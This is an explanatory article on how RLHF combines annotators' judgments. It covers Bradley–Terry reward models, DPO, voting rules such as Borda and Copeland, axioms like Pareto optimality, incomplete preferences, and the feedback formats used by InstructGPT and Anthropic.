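# Complete Rankings, Partial Rankings and Pairwise Comparisons in Preference Aggregation for RLHF

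## How RLHF turns human judgments into a collective preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly for language models, because people can usually recognize a good answer more easily than they can write rules for one. Annotators compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

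Annotators disagree, so RLHF has to combine their judgments into one standard. This is an example of preference aggregation, which social choice theory studies largely through voting. Most of the theory assumes that every voter ranks every option from best to worst, while RLHF annotators typically compare two responses or rank a few. Whether this difference matters depends on the details of the voting and RLHF procedures.

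### From judgments to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one large open model continued the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to produce text about a state governor, an executive order and other fragments of web text. A model also trained with RLHF and related methods named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

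RLHF began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents in 2017 to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of gameplay. Researchers then applied the method to summarizing text and following instructions, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Language models now also go through several other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is still used for what Lambert describes as style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

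The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI, started from the language model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The recipe has three steps:

1. Annotators wrote good responses to a set of prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
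2. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine responses from the model. The team split each ranking into pairs, so that four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36, and used the pairs to train a reward model, a function that gives any prompt and response a numerical score.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores.

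Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results led others in the field to adopt the same approach.

In the third step, the training algorithm does not simply chase the highest score. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

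where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the end of the first step. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from. When the penalty is weak, a small gap between two scores can shift a great deal of probability from one response to the other, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out. A slight error in how the reward model orders two responses can therefore have a large effect on what users see.

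### From verdicts to scores

Annotators report only which response is better, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, connects the two. It gives the chance that one response beats another as a function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

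The symbol ≻ means "is better than", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score means little on its own.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Suppose the dataset $D$ holds triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, each with a prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each triple, and its logarithm is a sum:

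$$\log L(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Developers adjust the reward model to maximize this sum. If the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the pair contributes about −0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the pair contributes about −2.13, so pairs misordered by a wide margin reduce the sum the most.

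The sum does not record who made each comparison. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other 40 prefer $y_2$. On that pair alone, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators agreed that $y_1$ was better but each had a 40% chance of pressing the wrong button. The standard reading of the model is the second one, in which annotators observe a single correct scale of quality with noise. That is reasonable for a question of arithmetic, but much less so for a question about politics or tact, where both groups may mean what they report.

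Annotators often disagree, even in a small, carefully chosen group. Ouyang and colleagues selected their annotators with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions, but the annotators still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers stated that their method aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly annotators and researchers, and not to human values in general.

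Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective with the KL penalty has a known best solution, in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

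The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood and train on the comparisons directly. This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same comparisons as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how annotators choose, so it faces the same problem when they disagree.

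### Ballots, profiles and an example

Social choice theory goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which aggregation methods could satisfy a given list of requirements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should draw on this work when they decide whom to ask for feedback, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

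The simplest way to connect the two fields is to fix one prompt and treat the annotators as voters and the possible responses as candidates. A ballot is everything one voter reports. In most of the theory, it is a complete ranking, which places every candidate above or below every other. The ranking is also transitive, so a voter who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. A profile is the collection of all ballots. When it does not matter which voter cast which ballot, the share of voters with each ranking is enough to describe the profile.

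Suppose a user asks a question with some risk attached. Response a answers it directly, response b gives the same answer with warnings, and response c refuses. The voters have these rankings:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| 35% | b ≻ c ≻ a |
| 5% | c ≻ b ≻ a |

Most voters rank the direct answer first and the refusal last. A large minority rank the answer with warnings first and prefer the refusal to the direct answer, and a few rank the refusal first.

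A pairwise majority table gives, for each pair of responses, the share of voters who prefer the first to the second. Only the first group, 60% of voters, ranks a above b or c, so a beats each of b and c with 60%. The first two groups, together 95% of voters, rank b above c, so b beats c with 95%.

| Share preferring the row to the column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 95% |
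| c | 40% | 5% | – |

### Four ways to read the same votes

Plurality picks the response that the most voters rank first. Here 60% of voters rank a first, 35% rank b first and 5% rank c first, so a wins.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Response a is one, since 60% prefer it to b and 60% prefer it to c. A Condorcet winner does not always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the classic example, in which a third of the voters rank x ≻ y ≻ z, a third rank y ≻ z ≻ x and a third rank z ≻ x ≻ y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so the majority preference is cyclic even though no individual voter's ranking is.

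The Copeland rule orders responses by how many others they beat in majority comparisons. Response a beats two, b beats one and c beats none, so the Copeland order is a ≻ b ≻ c. The size of each majority makes no difference, so b gets the same credit for beating c with 95% as it would with 51%.

Borda count gives a response one point for each response that a voter ranks below it. With three responses, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The average number of points per voter is:

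- a: 0.60 × 2 = 1.20
- b: 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.35
- c: 0.35 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.45

Response b wins. Adding up each row of the pairwise table gives the same totals (0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35 for b), because a response earns one point each time a voter prefers it to another response.

The rules differ in how they treat the 40% of voters who do not rank *a* first, all of whom rank it last. Those last-place rankings make no difference under plurality, or under Copeland as long as *a* keeps its majorities. Under Borda, they make *a* lose to *b*, since no voter ranks *b* last. Defenders of Borda would call *b* the sensible compromise. Critics would answer that a clear majority prefers *a* to *b* and that the rule rewards bland responses that nobody strongly dislikes.

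Borda and Condorcet began that argument, and nobody has settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which the rules' results differ even more. Plurality elects A, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last. C beats every other candidate head to head, and B has the highest Borda score, with 44 points to C's 38. Choosing a rule is therefore partly a judgment about what the group's preference ought to mean.

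### Requirements on the outcome

Social choice theorists often write down requirements, called axioms, and check which rules meet them, rather than comparing winners case by case. Two axioms come up repeatedly in work on RLHF.

Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the outcome ranks it higher too. The axiom doesn't constrain the outcome in the example, because voters disagree on every pair. If the last 5% of voters ranked b above c instead, every voter would agree on that pair, and any outcome with c above b would violate the axiom.

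Pairwise majority consistency requires the outcome to match the majority's pairwise preferences whenever those preferences form a ranking. In the example, majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, which gives the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c. Copeland returns this ranking, but Borda count returns b ≻ a ≻ c and so fails the axiom.

Every standard voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality, a very weak requirement, but reward models may not. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, and proved that Bradley–Terry training of such models can violate both axioms. One set of weights has to fit every comparison at once, so the best overall fit may reverse a unanimous preference because other comparisons count for more in the total. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for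 AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, look for a remedy in the design of the comparison data, while *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost by imposing the axioms on the reward model.

Even a reward model that can give each response any score could not match the votes in the example. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain. Response a beats b by 1.5 to 1 and b beats c by 19 to 1, so the formula predicts that a beats c by 28.5 to 1, or about 97% of the time, but the true share is 60%. Training has to compromise among the three pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the compromise follows the Borda order if all pairs are equally common in the data. However, developers often replace a split vote with the majority's verdict before training, and Halpern and colleagues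 note that the result then follows Copeland. For these voters, that step would change the top response from b to a.

All of these figures came from a profile in which every voter had ranked all three responses. An RLHF dataset typically consists of pairwise comparisons, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, and does not contain such a profile.

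## What the complete-ranking assumption says, and the case against it

To assume that every voter submits a complete ranking is to make four claims at once:

1. Each person has a complete and transitive preference over the responses.
2. Each person can report that preference.
3. Everyone reports on the same responses.
4. The responses form a fixed, finite list.

In an election with five candidates, all four assumptions are close enough to true that theorists seldom separate them. In RLHF, each has a different problem. Paying annotators for more time would help them report their preferences, but it wouldn't give them preferences they don't have or reduce the number of possible responses.

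### Whether people have complete preferences

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The standard economic theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, takes completeness as an axiom. Together with the theory's other axioms, it lets economists describe a person's preferences with a single utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.

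Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought that, like some of the others, it described real behavior inaccurately, but that unlike them it was also hard to accept as a standard for rational choice.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to care for a sick parent. One response is frank about the money, and another is more attentive to the family. An annotator may read both carefully and find neither better. This need not mean the annotator is indifferent, and philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether they are. If a clumsy sentence in the frank response is fixed, an annotator who had been exactly indifferent should now prefer that response, since any improvement breaks a tie. Many people would still find neither better. Philosophers call such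 options incomparable, although Ruth Chang argues that they do stand in a relation to each other, which she calls being "on a par".

A skeptic can reply that the annotator does have a preference and just can't detect it. This is hard to refute but makes little difference to anyone collecting data, because the annotator has no judgment to report in either case.

Aumann showed that much of utility theory holds without completeness. A person with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function. If the person prefers a to b, then a has the higher number, but a higher number for a does not imply that the person prefers it. (In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) says that one of the original theorems is false as stated but holds under stronger conditions.) *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, uses a set of utility functions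 for each person. The person prefers a to b only when every function in the set gives a higher number to a. In the example, one function might give higher numbers to frankness and another to kindness, and the annotator has no preference when the two functions rank the responses differently.

A reward model gives each response one score, so at best it works like Aumann's one-way utility function. The scores can match every preference an annotator has, but they will also rank pairs on which the annotator has no preference.

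The evidence against transitivity is weaker. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between two gambles at a time from a series of five. The first gave a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw each chance as the shaded part of a disc, and neighboring gambles looked almost the same. Several participants usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbors but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, so their preferences formed a cycle.

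Tversky had selected these participants because they seemed inclined to choose this way in an earlier session, so his experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are. He also had to add up choices from many repetitions, and a person whose ranking is transitive each day but changes from day to day can produce a cycle in the totals, just as Condorcet's three groups of voters do. Gaps in people's preferences are therefore a more serious problem for the assumption than cycles.

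### The work of reporting a ranking

Ten responses can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and they form 45 pairs. A sorting procedure can infer some of the answers from others, so an annotator doesn't have to judge all 45. But each comparison at best halves the number of possible orders, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 of them. Any procedure therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. For 100 responses, there are 4,950 pairs and the worst-case minimum is 525 comparisons.

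Ordinary feedback falls far short of this. If an annotator sees the ten responses as five separate pairs and judges each pair once, 113,400 complete rankings remain consistent with those judgments.

Sorting with 22 answers instead of 45 also relies on transitivity to infer the other 23. If the annotator's preferences have gaps or cycles, the procedure still returns a ranking, but it includes preferences the annotator never stated and might reject. Mistakes also accumulate. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 22 are right is about 32%.

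None of this rules out complete rankings of short lists. Four responses can be ordered in only 24 ways, and five comparisons are enough to sort them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* uses a dataset with 2,710 elections, and in each one five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Whether people can report a complete ranking depends mostly on the length of the list, and in RLHF somebody has to choose the few responses to include.

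### Elections and RLHF

In an election, every ballot lists the same candidates. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with RLHF, where each annotator sees a small subset of the responses and each response reaches a small subset of the annotators. Nothing guarantees which annotators will judge which responses, and the annotators may not represent the population that will use the model. If one person compares a with b and another compares b with c, the data include no direct comparison of a with c.

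Annotators also can't be given a complete list of possible responses to rank. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 fragments. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are far too many to list. Halpern and colleagues call the space of responses "effectively unbounded". The reward model has to generalize from the responses that annotators judged to new responses, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population.

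Elections and RLHF also have different purposes. Voters choose among the current candidates, while a reward model has to score responses that did not exist when the annotators gave their preferences. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that had to measure the quality of any future candidate as well as the current ones.

Dai and Fleisig treat each prompt together with its response as one alternative, because a single reward function has to score them all. A complete ranking would then have to place a good recipe above or below a good proof. Annotators never make such judgments, since they compare only responses to the same prompt, and many people would find the question meaningless. Dai and Fleisig assume for their analysis that all alternatives can be compared, which reintroduces the completeness assumption in a much more demanding form.

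Some axioms from voting theory, such as the requirement that a rule produce a single winner without ties, lose their purpose in this setting. Dai and Fleisig restate others for scores. Under their version of unanimity, if every voter in the population values one response above another by more than some margin ε, the reward model must also score the first response higher by more than ε, even if no annotator has seen either one.

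Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency is less convincing. It counts one response as preferred to another when voters value it more on average, rather than when a majority prefers it. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a by one point and 40% prefer b by two points. A majority prefers a, but b scores 0.2 points higher on average. The average can therefore contradict the majority, although Dai and Fleisig say it captures the idea of majority preference.

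### A linear model of voters

An axiom about responses that nobody has seen requires some account of what voters would think of them. Dai and Fleisig describe each response by a list of numerical features and each voter by the weights they give those features. Ge and colleagues do the same, and work out the consequences assuming that every voter submits a complete ranking.

In their model, each candidate $c$ is a prompt with a response, and has a known feature vector $\mathbf{x}_c$ with $d$ entries. A vector of weights $\theta$ gives it the reward

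$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_c\rangle=\theta_1x_{c,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{c,d}.$$

This corresponds to a reward model in which developers freeze a language model's internal representation of text and train only a final layer. Each voter $i$ ranks the candidates by the rewards that a personal vector $\theta_i$ assigns them. The voting rule takes the rankings as input, but not the vectors, and must return a ranking that some single vector could produce. Ge and colleagues call such rankings feasible.

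Most rankings are not feasible when there are many candidates and few features. Suppose three candidates have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward with a positive weight ranks them from highest value to lowest, and one with a negative weight does the reverse, so only two of the six orders are feasible, and neither puts the middle candidate first.

The model gives every voter a complete and transitive preference, because any two rewards are either equal or one is higher. This preference also covers responses that no one has written yet. The model therefore handles an unlimited number of responses by assuming more about the people who judge them.

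### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

The method that Ge and colleagues examined chooses $\theta$ to minimize a total loss over all voters and pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of voters who prefer a to b. With $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{z})$, this is Bradley–Terry training. Their proof that training can violate Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency covers not only this loss but any that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, as long as it can fall below its value at a tie.

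The counterexample starts with three candidates, each with two features: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). One group of voters ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, and a smaller group ranks them in reverse. If the first group has two thirds of the voters, Bradley–Terry training gives $\theta\approx(0.47,\,0)$, so the second feature gets no weight.

Each candidate then gets a near-copy. The copies a′, b′ and c′ all have a slightly lower first feature than their originals, and c′ also has a slightly higher second feature. The larger group ranks a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the smaller group ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. The two groups disagree about every pair except c′ and c, where both prefer c′.

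The table gives one numerical case, with weights that produce each group's ranking and the weights that Bradley–Terry training finds.

| Candidate | Features | Reward for the larger group, θ = (1, 4) | Reward for the smaller group, θ = (−1, 0) | Reward after training, θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
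| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The trained model scores c above c′ although every voter prefers c′, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair, but the model returns a different ranking.

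The reversal comes from the small difference between c′ and c. To score c′ higher, the model would need a second weight more than twice as large as the first, and it would then fit poorly on the pairs where voters disagree. Leaving c′ and c in the wrong order raises the loss for that pair only slightly, to 0.71 per voter from 0.69 for a tie.

The general proof works the same way. When the copies coincide with the originals, they don't change the best weights. When the copies move very slightly away, the best weights also move only slightly, and the model still ranks c′ and c in the wrong order. The published proof mistakenly gives (1, 1) as weights that produce the larger group's ranking, but those weights put c above c′. Weights with a large enough second entry, such as those in the table, fix the error. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* also notes that the proof has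 an incorrect value that can be corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy found a smaller counterexample, with four candidates, and showed that more flexible reward models don't remove the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree $k$, they constructed a counterexample with $k(k+1)+2$ candidates, and they have a similar result for small neural networks. The counterexamples have more candidates when the model is more flexible, so a flexible model avoids the problem on short lists of candidates but not on lists of every length.

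They did find that a linear model satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the two responses in each pair are equally far apart. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions, but developers could bring them closer by rescaling and reweighting them. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the conditions hold, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in this setting. If every voter has one of two weight vectors, it requires the outcome to jump from one vector to the other when the share of voters with a given vector crosses 50%, although many people would prefer a compromise.

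These are worst cases, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives some idea of how often the problem arises. On samples of 500 elections from the dataset, with five voters and four statements, a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A linear model trained specifically to avoid such reversals reduced these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. Unanimity among five people is fairly common, and it is much weaker evidence of general agreement than the unanimity the axiom is meant to cover.

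### A rule that respects unanimity

Ge and colleagues first tried replacing each split vote with the majority's choice before training. This ensures pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They proved that Pareto optimality can fail for every linear rule that considers only which response wins each pair and not by how much.

The proof uses nine candidates with four features. Eight of them come in opposite pairs, one pair for each feature, with a value of 1 or −1 on that feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth, c\*, has 1/5 on all four features. c\* beats every other candidate in the majority comparisons, but any linear rule has to rank some other candidate above it, because c\*'s reward is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight gets that whole weight as its reward.

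Ge and colleagues construct a group of five voters for each candidate the rule could choose, and all five prefer c\* to that candidate. Every voter ranks c\* second, so all five prefer c\* to any candidate that none of them ranks first. The groups all produce the same majority directions. A rule that uses only majority directions must therefore choose the same candidate for every group, which violates Pareto optimality for at least one of them.

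Their solution is to give the rule the unanimous preferences as well. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Work out each candidate's Copeland score, the number of others it beats by majority.
2. Consider only weight vectors that rank every unanimous pair correctly.
3. Put in first place the candidate with the highest Copeland score that one of those vectors can rank first.
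4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

Each check is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of candidates. In the six-candidate case, the larger group's ranking is both the Copeland ranking and feasible, so the rule returns it and places c′ above c.

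The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks first any candidate that a majority of voters rank first, and a winning candidate never loses because a voter moves it up. But it fails separability, which requires that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking under the rule, they also produce that ranking when they vote together.

### Whether the results survive without complete rankings

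Ge and colleagues concede that collecting complete rankings would be infeasible, but they argue that this does not undermine their work, for three reasons. First, Bradley–Terry training fails even with complete rankings, so the assumption only strengthens the negative results. Second, the new rule only needs to know which option in each pair most voters prefer and whether all voters agree, which developers can estimate by sampling. Third, developers could fit a weight vector to each voter's answers and infer the complete ranking from it.

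#### The negative results

The argument about Bradley–Terry training is sound. If each person in a large population makes one comparison, with people and pairs chosen at random, then in the six-candidate case about two thirds of the answers on each disputed pair will favor the larger group's choice, and all the answers on c′ and c will favor c′. Complete rankings would give these same shares, so with enough answers, training finds almost the same weights and reverses the same preference.

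The argument depends on which preferences the axioms refer to. Hollender and Kraiczy define Pareto optimality for partial data so that it applies to a pair only if every voter has compared that pair. In an ordinary RLHF dataset, no pair goes to every annotator, so training satisfies the axiom automatically. The negative result matters because it concerns the preferences people hold, including those they never reported.

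*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that doesn't affect Ge and colleagues' counterexample, though it might seem to contradict it. Xiao and colleagues show that if a single person labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. But they let the reward model give each response any score, without features. Also, when only one person judges a pair, the recorded majority is just that person's choice, so agreeing with it gives no assurance about the population.

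#### The sampled version of the rule

The second argument is partly right. Sampling does reveal which option in a pair the majority prefers, but the number of answers needed depends on how close the vote is. If the population splits 60 to 40, 100 answers give the wrong majority or a tie only about 3% of the time. If it splits 51 to 49, it takes about 6,800 answers to get the right majority 95% of the time. Mistakes on such close pairs may not matter much, since nearly half the population prefers the option chosen by mistake.

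Unanimity is different, because we can establish it only by asking the whole population. Suppose 100 randomly chosen people all prefer a to b. If 3% of the population disagreed, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. We can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% disagree. In a population of a million, almost 30,000 people could still disagree. About 3,000 unanimous answers would lower the limit to 0.1%.

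Ordinary mistakes cause the opposite error. If everyone prefers a to b but annotators press the wrong button 5% of the time, the chance that 100 answers all agree is about 0.6%. A rule that requires perfect agreement would then miss nearly all unanimous preferences.

Developers could instead treat any preference with at least 97% support as binding. For many purposes this is sensible, and perhaps preferable to requiring unanimity, since it seems odd that one dissenter in a million should cancel a requirement. But the rule relies on a single ranking being able to satisfy all the binding preferences. Unanimous preferences always meet this condition, because every voter's own ranking contains all of them, whereas near-unanimous preferences can conflict. For example, suppose 34 responses are arranged in a circle, and 34 equal groups of voters each rank them by starting from a different response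 and going around in the same direction. Every response then beats the next with 33 of the 34 groups, or 97.1% of voters, and the preferences form a cycle that no ranking can satisfy.

The same thing can happen in the linear model without a cycle. Suppose 1% of voters dissent on each of 100 pairs, with different dissenters every time. Any one of these pairs will look unanimous in a sample of 100 answers about 37% of the time. If developers treated all 100 pairs as unanimous, no voter in the population would agree with the whole list, and there might be no weight vector that does either. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that when no such vector exists, the rule cannot fill even first place and returns nothing. The paper proposes an alternative that lets each response's score depart slightly from the linear formula, so that an answer always exists. However, those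 corrections apply only to responses in the data, so developers can't use them to score new ones.

Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they think it is still worth studying because a method that goes against a unanimous preference ignores the strongest possible sign of agreement. That is a good reason to use the axiom as a test of training methods, but it doesn't help a developer who has to find the unanimous pairs.

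The difficulty mostly disappears in a setting Hollender and Kraiczy suggest, where the voters are written principles instead of people. A developer might have three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and can ask an AI judge which of two responses better satisfies each one. If the judge compares every pair on all three principles, the developer can check unanimity directly, although only as reliably as the judge applies the principles.

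#### Inferred rankings

Fitting a weight vector to each voter would give complete rankings in a formal sense. Others had used this approach before Ge and colleagues suggested it. Its accuracy depends on how many answers each person gives.

The linear model also assumes much of what it is supposed to provide. Every weight vector produces a complete and transitive ranking, so the model assigns a preference even between two responses that an annotator finds incomparable. A few answers cannot show that the model is wrong. The dataset of ranked statements describes each statement with 768 features. If a person has made at most 768 comparisons and the feature differences are linearly independent, some weight vector fits their answers perfectly, even if they answered at random. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* concludes that developers cannot test whether voters' rankings are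 linear without collecting complete rankings.

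## What annotators are asked in practice

Developers sometimes ask annotators for a complete ranking of a short list of responses, but the most common task is choosing between two. Some developers add a scale for how much better the chosen response is, ask for the best of several responses, or have annotators rate each response separately. Chat products also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from users.

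The formats differ in how much of a ranking they reveal and how much an annotator has to read. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs and have 24 possible rankings. The table shows how much of the ranking one annotator's answer determines, assuming the annotator has a complete ranking.

| What the person does | Responses read | Pairs settled (of 6) | Rankings still possible (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
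| Chooses between two | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Picks the best of four | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Picks the best and the worst of four | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ranks all four | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Rates each of the four | 4 | 6, if no scores tie | 1, if no scores tie |
| Gives one response a thumbs up or down | 1 | 0 | 24 |

Unlike rankings, ratings also record whether the annotator thinks even the best response is any good. A thumbs up does too, but it doesn't show which of two responses is better, because the user normally sees only one. It also comes only from users who choose to click.

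### Rankings of four to nine responses

For OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster. Ranking K responses produces K(K−1)/2 pairs, so an annotator who ranks nine produces 36 pairs, or four per response read, compared with half a pair per response when choosing between two.

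However, the 36 pairs are not independent evidence, because the eight comparisons between neighbors in a ranking of nine responses determine the other 28. The ranking is one of 362,880 possible orders, so it carries as much information as about 18.5 yes-or-no answers. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs but carries as much information as about 4.6 answers. All pairs from a ranking also share a prompt and an annotator, so an annotator who overlooks an error in one of nine responses may misjudge all eight pairs that include it.

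Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained the reward model on them as if they were unrelated. The model overfit after a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. This happened because each response in a list of K appears in K−1 pairs, so one pass could adjust the model to the same text up to eight times.

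The team's solution was to process all the pairs from a prompt together, as a single training example with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where the sum covers every pair in the ranking. The model then scores each response once and reuses that score in all its pairs, which also saves a great deal of computation. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model predicted held-out comparisons much better.

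The fraction in front of the sum gives every prompt the same weight. A ranking of nine responses therefore counts the same as a ranking of four, and each of its pairs has one sixth the weight of a pair from the shorter ranking. This seems a sensible way to handle repeated evidence, but it doesn't increase the number of people who gave judgments. About 40 contractors produced the roughly 33,000 rankings, which contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were dropped.

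Ouyang and colleagues checked whether some annotators' rankings predicted those of others. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences in the new group, compared with 72.4% in the groups they were trained on. The drop is small, but the annotators were contractors hired through the same process and given the same instructions.

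### Choices and strength scales

To collect Anthropic's early data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The chosen response became part of the conversation, which typically included about four such choices. In one version of the task, annotators asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

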